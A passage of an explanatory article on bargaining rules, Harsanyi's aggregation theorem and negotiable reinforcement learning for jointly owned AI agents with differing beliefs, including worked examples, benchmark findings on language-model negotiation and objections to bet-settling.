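The proof first uses scale invariance to rescale the payoffs so that disagreement is worth (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is worth (1, 1). No achievable point then has a sum above 2, because the line from (1, 1) to such a point would pass through points with a product above 1. The achievable set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which no sum exceeds 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to select (1, 1) in the larger set, and contraction independence then requires it to select the same point in the original set. Dropping the symmetry axiom allows other rules, including versions of the Nash rule that give one party more bargaining power.

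The rules differ in how they respond to changes in the concert game. Each cell of this table gives the probability of Bach.

| Change to the game | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| All Bob's payoffs triple | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Bach may have at most a 50% chance | 50% | 29% | 0% | 50% |
| Bob's payoff from Bach rises from 1 to 1.4 | 100% | 63% | 0% | 100% |
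| Alice's payoff from Bach rises from 4 to 6 | 75% | 57% | 0% | 100% |

When Bob's payoffs triple, the utilitarian rule switches from Bach to Stravinsky, and the egalitarian rule moves most of the way to Bach. Both rules therefore violate scale invariance.

A cap on the probability of Bach leaves the fair coin toss available, so the Nash rule still selects it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not, because the cap lowers the most Alice could get from 4 to 3. The rule therefore violates contraction independence. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived it from Nash's other three axioms and **individual monotonicity**, which requires that a party not lose when the achievable set grows without raising the most the other party could get.

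The Nash rule violates that axiom, as the table's fourth row shows. If Bob likes Bach a little more than before, the rule sends both owners to Bach every time, and Bob's expected payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, his payoff instead rises to about 1.63.

But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can also leave one party worse off when the other's prospects improve. If Alice's payoff from Bach rises to 6, Bob's expected payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.43. An overview table by Stastny and colleagues lists the rule as satisfying a general monotonicity property, under which higher payoffs never make anyone worse off. Kıbrıs states more precisely that the rule satisfies individual monotonicity but violates this strong form.

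*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) derives the egalitarian rule from a separate set of axioms. This rule has strong monotonicity but not scale invariance. The utilitarian rule has neither property. It also does not depend on the disagreement point, so it can select an agreement that one party would refuse, such as sending both robots to Alice's shop when Bob would do better with his own robot doing his chores.

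### Prediction and fairness

Kıbrıs distinguishes two uses of a bargaining rule: predicting what negotiators will agree on, and recommending what they should agree on, as an arbitrator would. Nash intended his solution as a prediction for rational bargainers of equal skill, and a later model of haggling supports it. In that model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and every rejection reduces its value. As the parties become more patient, the division approaches the Nash solution. Because the result depends on the protocol and the discount factor (how much value remains after each rejection), Garrido-Merchán writes that reporting a negotiation result without them "reports almost nothing".

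A bargaining rule that predicts outcomes well may still be a poor standard of fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing one unit of money. A share of x is worth x to Alice, and the rest is worth √(1 − x) to Bob, who is averse to risk. The Nash rule gives Alice two thirds of the money, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives her about 62%. If Bob had Alice's attitude to risk, each rule would split the money equally. Bob gets less because he is more cautious, but his caution gives Alice no obvious claim to a larger share. He also has a reason to hide his caution. Kıbrıs explains that under the Nash rule, each party does best by appearing as tolerant of risk as possible. If both do so when dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares.

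A party can also gain from a better alternative to agreement. If Bob had a dinner invitation worth 1.5 to him, the Nash rule would select Stravinsky for certain instead of the coin toss. The parties therefore have a motive to manipulate the disagreement point. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some evidence on which rule people find fair, from an experiment in which they preferred a solution closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than to Nash's.

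### What impartiality can rule out

Stastny and colleagues describe a more lopsided concert game, in which one concert is worth (15, 10) and the other (1, 11). Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, because Bob gets slightly more from the concert that Alice barely enjoys. Yet it seems unreasonable for Bob to insist on (1, 11).

Any welfare function that meets two modest requirements ranks (1, 11) below (15, 10). The function must be **impartial**, meaning that swapping the players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged, and it must give a higher score to an outcome that is better for both players. By impartiality, (1, 11) has the same score as (11, 1), even though (11, 1) isn't achievable in this game. Since (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players, it must score higher than both (11, 1) and (1, 11).

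The same argument cannot be used to choose between (4, 1) and (2, 2). Swapping the players' payoffs turns (4, 1) into (1, 4), which is better than (2, 2) for one player and worse for the other. The argument also depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. If Bob's payoffs were ten times as large, the comparison would be between (15, 100) and (1, 110). Swapping the payoffs in (1, 110) gives (110, 1), and (15, 100) is not better than that for both players.

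Impartiality also does not rule out (1, 11) as one possible result of a lottery. The egalitarian rule would choose a lottery with a two-thirds chance of (15, 10) and a one-third chance of (1, 11), because it is worth about 10.33 to each player. Compared with (15, 10) for certain, Alice loses 4.67 on average so that Bob can gain 0.33.

Impartiality helps most in symmetric games. If the two concerts are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3) to the owners, a fair coin toss gives each owner 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues argue that every impartial welfare function selects the coin toss, although the utilitarian rule ranks it equal to either concert because the total is always 5.

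### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities up. His aggregation theorem has four premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, so the person values a lottery at the average utility of its results.
- The group's preferences, or those of an agent that acts for it, obey the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between lotteries A and B, so is the group. If someone prefers A and nobody prefers B, the group prefers A.
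- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible results of each choice.

It follows that the group ranks its options by a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with fixed positive weights. For a jointly owned agent, Critch and Russell put the result in terms of policies: if the principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities. (They also show that fixed weights no longer suffice when beliefs differ, which is the starting point of negotiable reinforcement learning.)

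This is because a convex set of achievable points has a straight line touching it at any Pareto-optimal point, with no achievable point beyond the line. The slope of the line gives the weights. In the concert game the line is u₁ + 2u₂ = 6, so Alice's weight is one third and Bob's is two thirds.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The weighted sum favours Bach if Alice's weight is above one third and Stravinsky if it is below. At exactly one third, every mixture of the two concerts has the same score. No weights make a fair coin toss between the concerts score higher than both, but the Nash product does rank it higher, with 4.5 for the coin toss and 4 for each concert.

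A group that follows the Nash rule can prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results. Someone who values a lottery by its expected payoff never does, so the group breaks Harsanyi's second premise. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is consistent with the paper's conditions for a rational group preference. A utilitarian can take this as a reason to reject both rules. But anyone who thinks Alice and Bob should toss a coin because it gives each a chance can reject the premise instead. Groups may reasonably care about how they reach a result as well as what the result is.

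### Comparing utilities between people

Choosing weights means deciding how much a point of Alice's utility should count against a point of Bob's. Nash's theory derives utility from a person's choices between lotteries, and those choices don't show whether Alice's 4 represents more satisfaction than Bob's 2. Nash's solution doesn't require this comparison because it is scale invariant, meaning that rescaling either person's utility doesn't change which outcome is selected.

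Bargaining rules that don't compare people's utilities on a common scale ignore information that most people would want to use. Suppose Alice needs the last dose of a medicine to survive, and Bob wants it for a mild headache. If neither gets it without an agreement, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give each of them a 50% chance. A utilitarian or egalitarian rule could account for the difference in need, but it would require a common scale, and Bob would have a reason to exaggerate his headache.

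In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) argues that bargaining itself makes utilities comparable, because the parties must decide "how badly they want" something as well as what they want. Such comparisons may aim at efficiency (the largest total) or equity (a fair share of the gain). In the concert game, the coin toss meets both aims if each of Bob's points counts double, since it is then worth (3, 3) and no agreement has a total above 6. Nash's proof implies that his solution always meets both aims in some choice of utility units. But these units come from the shape of the achievable set, not from evidence about how much Alice and Bob enjoy music, so they cannot be used to decide who needs the medicine more.

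### How language models divide the gains

All four rules select an agreement from the parties' utilities and, except for the utilitarian rule, the disagreement point. Agreements between language models appear to depend on other things, such as the opening offer. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models bargained over several attributes of a deal and inferred their partners' preferences accurately, but the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each attribute. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 trading tasks and scored deals by both the total gain and the product of the two sides' gains. The models reached agreement easily, but often failed to maximize the total gain, divide it evenly, or both.

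Models sometimes default to equal division. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. Equal requests were most common with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and least common with GPT-5 Mini. The egalitarian rule concerns the agents' gains rather than the quantities they receive. If one agent needs the resource more for its project, equal division can leave the agents with unequal gains and make both worse off than a different division would.

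Some models are good at creating joint value. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave models a job negotiation from a business-school course. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96% of the largest possible total gain on average, compared with 87% for pairs of students and 80% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. That measure doesn't show how the negotiators divided the gain. Negotiators can also reach similar totals through different behaviour. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

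*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) includes 141 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of the symmetric concert game. The 15 models tested reached a matching outcome 47% of the time on average, slightly less than the 50% expected if each side tossed its own coin. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, did so 68% of the time. These scenarios cannot show which rule a model prefers, because the same outcomes are best by the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash scores. An asymmetric game, in which the rules conflict, would be more informative.

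Models show clearer preferences when they divide goods among other people than when they bargain for themselves, but the results depend on the task. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), most models put total output well ahead of equality, though brief threats or temptations in the prompt could make them more egalitarian. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four older models for the fairest way to divide a few objects. The models rarely proposed the most equal division unless it had some other merit, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equality when given a list of possible divisions.

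*Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that more recent models are especially likely to call a division fair if it is envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share. Envy-freeness does not require comparing different people's utilities, because each person judges all the shares by their own values.

Developers can also train a model on a rule of their choice. *GTAlign* (2025) considers a family of welfare functions that combine the user's welfare U with the model's welfare L:

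W = [(U^ρ + L^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 this is the utilitarian average, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the welfare of whichever side is worse off. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes √(UL), which ranks outcomes as the Nash product does when both sides get zero utility from disagreement. *GTAlign* uses √(UL) for training, partly because it is zero if either side gets nothing.

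## Negotiable reinforcement learning: one policy for owners with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared beliefs, but the owners of a robot may disagree about facts as well as goals. If they do, both may think a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities is worse than another they could have built. Negotiable reinforcement learning is an attempt to describe the policies for which no such alternative exists.

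Critch published the main theorem in January 2017, and he and Russell restated it that November. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added an experiment and appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

The motive throughout was to make sharing a powerful AI system more attractive than racing to build a rival one. When the first paper appeared, Critch worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper*, argues that it matters far less whose values a superintelligent machine serves than whether it is aligned with anyone's. If so, rival developers would have a strong reason to work together. But they hold very different beliefs about how hard alignment is, and the announcement suggests that formal ways of resolving disagreements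 could make cooperation look more worthwhile to them.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said people with different beliefs should share control of AI systems because sharing is fairer and because people who share something don't have to fight over it. Pareto optimality helps avoid such fights. Suppose a draft agreement is worth 5 to Bob, but a better one would be worth 7 to him at no cost to Alice. If Bob could get 6 on his own, he will reject the draft, even though he would have accepted the better agreement. A mediator who doesn't know what each party could get elsewhere does best to propose an agreement that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another.

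### The model

Each owner's outlook is a POMDP, and the two POMDPs share their actions, observations and number of steps. Let hᵢ be the robot's history at step i, meaning everything it has observed so far and everything it did before. Under a policy π, owner j gives a particular run of states, observations and actions the probability

Pⱼ(s₁) × ∏ᵢ Pⱼ(oᵢ | sᵢ) · π(aᵢ | hᵢ) · Pⱼ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first factor is the owner's belief about the starting state. For each step, the product multiplies the chances of the observation, the robot's action, and the next state. The owners may disagree about every factor except π(aᵢ | hᵢ), which they both know because they chose the policy together.

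The owners also need common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they build the robot, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Otherwise Alice might learn that Bob is nearly sure of something she doubts, wonder what he has seen, and change her mind. The theorem applies to owners who already know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

A result by Robert Aumann implies that such owners cannot have started from the same prior, meaning the same beliefs before any evidence. Critch told Filan that this is not a major obstacle, since real people differ in their genes, culture and education and so don't share a prior. He found the common-knowledge assumption less realistic, because two people can argue at length about whether a lack of privacy causes distress without noticing that they mean different things by "distress".

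### The cake

All three papers use the same example, with small variations. Alice and Bob's robot is about to find a cake. It can give the whole cake to either owner or half to each. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot splits the cake, each owner gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By Alice's beliefs, this policy is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 to her. By Bob's beliefs, it is worth 27 to him. Both therefore prefer it to splitting, although they know that one of them will get nothing. In effect, they have made a bet on the colour. (An observer who thought the two colours equally likely would value the bet at only 15 for each owner, which is one reason to doubt that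 such bets are desirable.)

A robot that looks at the cake and then applies a fixed weighting cannot carry out this policy. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving Alice the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The colour appears nowhere in these scores:

- If r is below one third, Bob always gets the whole cake, so Alice gets 0.
- If r is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and each owner gets 20.
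- If r is above two thirds, Alice always gets the whole cake, so Bob gets 0.

The boundary cases need a separate check because the robot could use the colour to break a tie. At r = 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. No matter how the robot breaks the tie, Alice gets at most half a cake, so her expected utility is at most 20. The same holds for Bob at r = 2/3. So every fixed weighting leaves at least one owner with an expected utility of 20 or less, when both could have had 27.

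The robot can carry out the bet if it changes the weights when it sees the cake. Suppose it starts with weights of one half and multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to the observed colour. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake is green, the robot gives it to Bob.

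A difference in beliefs doesn't always change what the robot does. Suppose each owner is confident to degree p in their own colour, and the starting weights are equal. The bet is worth 30p to each owner, which is more than the 20 from splitting the cake only if p is above two thirds. When the robot sees a red cake, it also compares 30p with 20, because its weights are then p and 1 − p. If the owners were only 60% confident, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and the robot would split the cake whatever its colour.

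### The theorem

The general result covers any number of steps and any pair of compatible POMDPs. It states that a policy π is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it chooses the robot's action at every history h to maximise

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | h, α].

Here α is a probability distribution over the next action. Pⱼ(o | a) is the probability that owner j assigned to the observations so far, given the robot's actions. Eⱼ[Uⱼ | h, α] is the utility that owner j would expect, given the history h, if the robot drew its next action from α and followed π afterwards.

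**Weights on whole policies.** The proof starts from a lemma, similar to Harsanyi's formula, that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises w₁E₁(π) + w₂E₂(π) for some non-negative weights that sum to 1. The weights again come from the slope of a line that touches the set of achievable payoffs, which here is a convex polygon. This argument works even if E₁ and E₂ are based on different beliefs.

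In the cake example, the robot has three options for each of two colours, so there are nine policies without randomisation, five of which are Pareto-optimal. The last column of the table shows, to two decimal places, the starting weights for Alice that select each one.

| Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 0.05 |
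| split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 0.95 |

No weight selects the policy of splitting the cake regardless of its colour. These weights are fixed, but they apply to whole policies that each owner judges in advance. The robot that failed earlier applied its fixed weights after seeing the cake.

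Under Critch and Russell's strict definition of Pareto optimality, the lemma fails when one weight is zero. Suppose the cake comes with a candle that Alice would like and Bob doesn't care about. With all the weight on Bob, a policy that gives him the cake and throws the candle away scores as high as one that gives him the cake and Alice the candle. The wasteful policy is Pareto-optimal only under the weaker definition used in Critch's first paper and by Desai and colleagues, so the lemma holds as stated in both of those papers. Requiring both weights to be above zero fixes Critch and Russell's version, because every strictly Pareto-optimal point of a polygon maximises some weighted sum with two positive weights.

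We can combine the two POMDPs into one by adding a hidden coin toss. Before anything else happens, a biased coin B lands on 1 with probability w₁ or on 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on 1, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's score is Alice's utility. If it lands on 2, Bob's beliefs and utility apply instead. The robot never sees the coin, and its expected score under π is w₁E₁(π) + w₂E₂(π), the same sum as in the lemma. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal for the two owners exactly when it is optimal for this single POMDP for some choice of weights.

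**Bayes' rule.** As the robot makes observations, it learns about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on j, given the history, is proportional to wⱼ · Pⱼ(o | a). The policy's own action probabilities drop out of the calculation, because they are the same under both outlooks. For two owners, the rule is easiest to use as odds:

new odds on Alice = old odds on Alice × (Alice's probability for the observation ÷ Bob's probability for it).

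An optimal policy for a single POMDP maximises the expected score at every history that can occur, assuming that it will also act optimally later, so we can find it by working backwards from the last step. At history h, the expected score is the probability that the coin landed on 1 times Alice's expected utility, plus the probability that it landed on 2 times Bob's. Substituting the probabilities from Bayes' rule and dropping their shared denominator gives the formula in the theorem.

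If the owners have the same beliefs, P₁(o | a) and P₂(o | a) are always equal and cancel out. This leaves a fixed weighted sum, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case.

The theorem requires the robot to use each owner's own beliefs to estimate how much an action will benefit that owner. If Alice trusts the key scanner and Bob doesn't, a report of "kitchen" raises the estimated value of searching the kitchen more for Alice than for Bob. The robot also has to give more priority to the owner whose beliefs better predicted what it observed, which is called **bet-settling**. An owner who forecasts better thus gets more say over what the robot tries to achieve, even if the forecast was about something neither owner cares about.

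Critch illustrates this with a disagreement about the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that they will appear tomorrow, and Bob thinks the chance is 20%. If the owners start with equal weights and the Horsemen appear, Alice's weight becomes 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times Bob's, or about 82% of the total. If they don't appear, her weight becomes 0.1/0.8 = 1/8 of Bob's, or about 11% of the total. Under a Pareto-optimal policy, the robot settles such bets at every step, on terms that leave no further bet that both owners would want.

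The coin is only a device for the proof, since it ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about which utility is right. But Critch suggests that it may resemble something in human experience. A person who gave weight to several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, and shifted the weights in this way might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

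### The frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the theory in a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery and that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not aim for.

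Principal 1 assigns probability 1 to a successful move, while principal 2 assigns it 0.8. Each success multiplies the odds on principal 1 by 1.25, so eight in a row multiply them by about 6. Principal 1 assigns probability 0 to a slip, so a single slip reduces the odds to zero, and no later success can raise them again.

The researchers computed the agent's policy with point-based value iteration, which finds good actions for a sample of possible beliefs (here, 331 belief points) instead of for all of them. In a world without slips, the agent headed for goal 2 at first but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. In a slippery world, it happened to slip on its first move and went to goal 2.

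A principal who is losing the bet may want to abandon the arrangement. To estimate how much future reward the losing principal would expect, the researchers ran 100 simulations from each point along the agent's path. Each started from the agent's current position and weights, in a world that worked as that principal believed. In the world without slips, principal 2's forecast stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, principal 1's forecast collapsed after the first move.

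Principal 2's optimism was reasonable, given the belief that the slip probability was 0.2. Under that belief, the chance of eight successes in a row was only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so principal 2 would have expected a slip to decide the outcome sooner. Principal 1 took a larger risk by being certain. If principal 1 had allowed a 1% chance of slipping, a slip would have divided the odds by 20 instead of reducing them to zero, and about 14 successful moves would have restored them.

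The experiment tested planning, since the agent had both principals' models from the start and did not have to learn by trial and error. In the reviews NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer objected to the term "reinforcement learning" for this reason. Another asked for a test in a partially observed world, since the agent on the lake could always see where it was. The agent's behaviour shifted as predicted, but only in one small environment where the principals' beliefs were simple enough to write down exactly. The experiment did not test agents that have to learn what their owners believe and want.

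### What the owners still have to settle

The theorem describes the efficient policies but does not determine which one the owners should adopt. Giving Bob the cake regardless of its colour is Pareto-optimal, but Alice would have no reason to agree to it. The owners have to bargain over the starting weights, perhaps using a welfare function. This is easy in the cake example because, if disagreement is worth 0 to both owners, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules all select the bet that gives each of them 27.

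Bargaining is harder when one owner has a good alternative. Suppose Alice could get 28 without Bob. She would reject (27, 27). She would accept (29, 18), but Bob might want more. A fair coin toss between the two policies would give them (28, 22.5), but no choice of weights singles out that compromise. At a weight of 9/11 for Alice, the two policies and every mixture of them have the same score, and at any other weight the compromise scores lower than some other policy. Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly, so that the straight edges of the polygon become curves and each point on them has its own weights.

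The owners also need a reason to be honest, because an owner can gain by lying about their beliefs. One NeurIPS reviewer thought that the framework removes this problem, since an owner gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. But suppose that in the cake example Alice is 90% sure of red but claims to think the colours equally likely, and the starting weights stay equal. If the cake is red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's becomes 0.5/0.1 = 5, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to about 0.36, which is high enough that the robot splits the cake rather than give it all to Bob. The lie raises Alice's expected utility from 27 to 29 by her true beliefs, and lowers Bob's from 27 to 18 by his.

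Critch listed honest reporting and trade in information as open problems in the first paper. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, she might accept a smaller weight in return for learning what he saw, but the theorem contains no procedure for such a trade. The model also assumes a clean boundary between the machine and its surroundings, and this assumption fails if others can copy or simulate the machine.

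### Owners who differ in patience

Later work has extended the idea of changing weights to owners who discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts from an example about procrastination. Each day an agent either works or plays. One objective values a day of play at 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so play tomorrow counts half as much as play today. The other values a day of work at 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The two objectives could belong to one person or to two owners. Adding them with equal weights gives these values:

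| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent adds up the objectives the same way tomorrow, it will face the same choice and again decide to play. It will play forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

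Pitis proves that no fixed weighting avoids this problem in general. The proof assumes that the combined preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, are indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, and are consistent over time, so that tomorrow's actions are ranked the same way today and tomorrow. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on the two objectives, γ₁ and γ₂ their discount factors, and γ the discount factor of the combined preferences. These assumptions imply that w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ, so if neither weight is zero, both objectives must have the same discount factor.

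The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After a day of play, the weights in the example are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play followed by work forever is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. The agent therefore starts work, as planned. This rule requires the agent to store only one extra number per objective rather than its whole history.

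This resembles bet-settling, with a discount factor in place of the probability of an observation. Critch and Russell's theorem already allows for different discount factors over a finite number of steps, because their utilities apply to whole sequences of events and can include any discounting from the first day onward. Unlike the outcome of a bet, though, the shift towards the more patient owner is predictable from the start, because the less patient owner's share of the weight shrinks towards zero whatever the agent observes.

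Consistency over time also lets the first day's preferences control every later day, which is a problem if the owners change their minds or a new generation takes over. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent averages the shifted weights, which count for a share η, with the weights that its owners would choose afresh. In a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to prefer occasional play, η = 1 makes it follow the original plan forever, which has a value of 3.20 by the first day's standards. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Later preferences then affect what the agent does, while the value by the first day's standards falls only slightly, to 3.105. With η = 0, it falls to 2.635.

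Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, worked out how to compute the best policy for owners with different discount factors. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. They can expand it once, at a cost of 1 million each, and then earn 6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The formula in the paper gives these discounted payoffs, in millions:

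| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait two years. An agent that cannot count the years cannot follow that plan. It could expand with probability one quarter each year, but the total would then be only 13.67. (The paper gives one quarter as the probability of waiting, but its total matches a one-quarter chance of expanding.) Alice and Bob earn identical sums, so they disagree only because one is more patient than the other.

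In general, the agent should eventually adopt the policy that is best for the most patient owner, because the other owners' stakes in the distant future shrink faster. If several policies are equally good for that owner, the next most patient owner breaks the tie. The algorithm finds this long-run policy first, then works backwards through the early steps, where a different action may raise the total. It runs in polynomial time unless two discount factors are extremely close together. The best policy without memory is worse for the owners, and finding it is NP-hard even with only two owners who receive the same rewards.

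Both of these extensions assume that the owners agree on the probabilities. Pitis prefers to reconcile the owners' beliefs where possible, because a robot that knows more than its owners may serve them badly if it relies on their separate beliefs. Bahmani and colleagues also fix the welfare function in advance as the sum of the owners' discounted payoffs, although scaling up an owner's rewards gives that owner more priority.

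Other welfare functions are harder to combine with learning. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that standard methods such as Q-learning, in which an agent learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error, don't directly carry over to every welfare criterion. These methods rely on a recursion that some criteria lack. It also says that agents with different time preferences or risk tolerance will need richer welfare criteria than ones that treat everyone symmetrically. The weighted sum in negotiable reinforcement learning keeps the recursion, because the hidden coin turns the owners' problem into an ordinary POMDP. Owners who want to maximise the Nash product of their expected utilities can still use the weighted sum, but they first have to find the weights that give the Nash solution and, if several policies tie at those weights, agree on how to mix them.

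## Objections to negotiable reinforcement learning

The case for a robot that settles bets between its owners rests on four premises:

1. The owners judge a policy before the robot acts, each by their own beliefs.
2. If both owners prefer one policy to another on that basis, the robot should not follow the one they like less.
3. The owners report their beliefs and utilities honestly.
4. Both owners keep to the agreement once the robot is at work.

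If all four premises hold, the robot should follow a Pareto-optimal policy, and by the theorem it must shift priority toward the owner who predicts better. A critic can accept the proof but reject a premise, and economists had found problems with all four long before anyone applied them to robots.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the cake's colour to splitting the cake, but only because each is 90% sure of a different colour. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this **spurious unanimity**, meaning that people rank two options the same way for conflicting reasons.

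In Mongin's example, a poor country could have a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but whichever forecast is right, one group will be disappointed.

Such cases are easy to construct. If Alice prefers outcome c to outcome c′ and thinks event E more likely than not, while Bob prefers c′ to c and thinks E less likely than not, then both prefer "c if E happens, otherwise c′" to the reverse. If c is Alice getting the cake and E is the cake being red, this arrangement is worth 27 to each of them and the reverse is worth 3. Mongin shows that under the standard axioms of expected utility, if two people have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are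 infinitely many cases like this.

He concludes that spurious agreement gives a third party no reason to do what everyone wants. A preference is not a reason in itself, so someone who decides for others has to look at the grounds for their preferences, and here those grounds conflict. The agreement therefore doesn't settle the question, though the third party isn't obliged to do the opposite.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example. Two gentlemen can fight a duel or call it off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. Calling it off is therefore not Pareto-optimal, and a robot servant they owned jointly would have to help them fight if it followed the theorem.

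A good reply is that Alice and Bob decide for themselves, unlike Mongin's third party, who decides for other people. The aim is to offer them a shared robot that both would choose over separate ones, and they can only choose by the beliefs they have at the time. Gilboa and colleagues allow for this. They claim only that society should not use the duellists' agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

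This reply works for dividing a cake, but it is much weaker for the two countries that Critch wants to keep out of an arms race, because a government that bets on its own forecast also bets on behalf of citizens who may not share that forecast. If each government is 90% sure that it understands the world better, both may welcome an agreement that gives nearly everything to whichever turns out to be right. The other country's citizens would then be left with very little.

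A NeurIPS reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper doubted that people would accept a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The owners' utilities can account for part of this objection. If each owner would feel so bad about the other getting no cake that a whole cake was worth only 21, the bet would be worth 0.9 × 21 = 18.9. That is less than the value of half a cake, so a robot with equal starting weights would split it. But utilities in this model depend only on what actually happens, so they can't represent Bob's objection to what the robot would have done if the cake had been another colour.

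### Robots that do not settle bets

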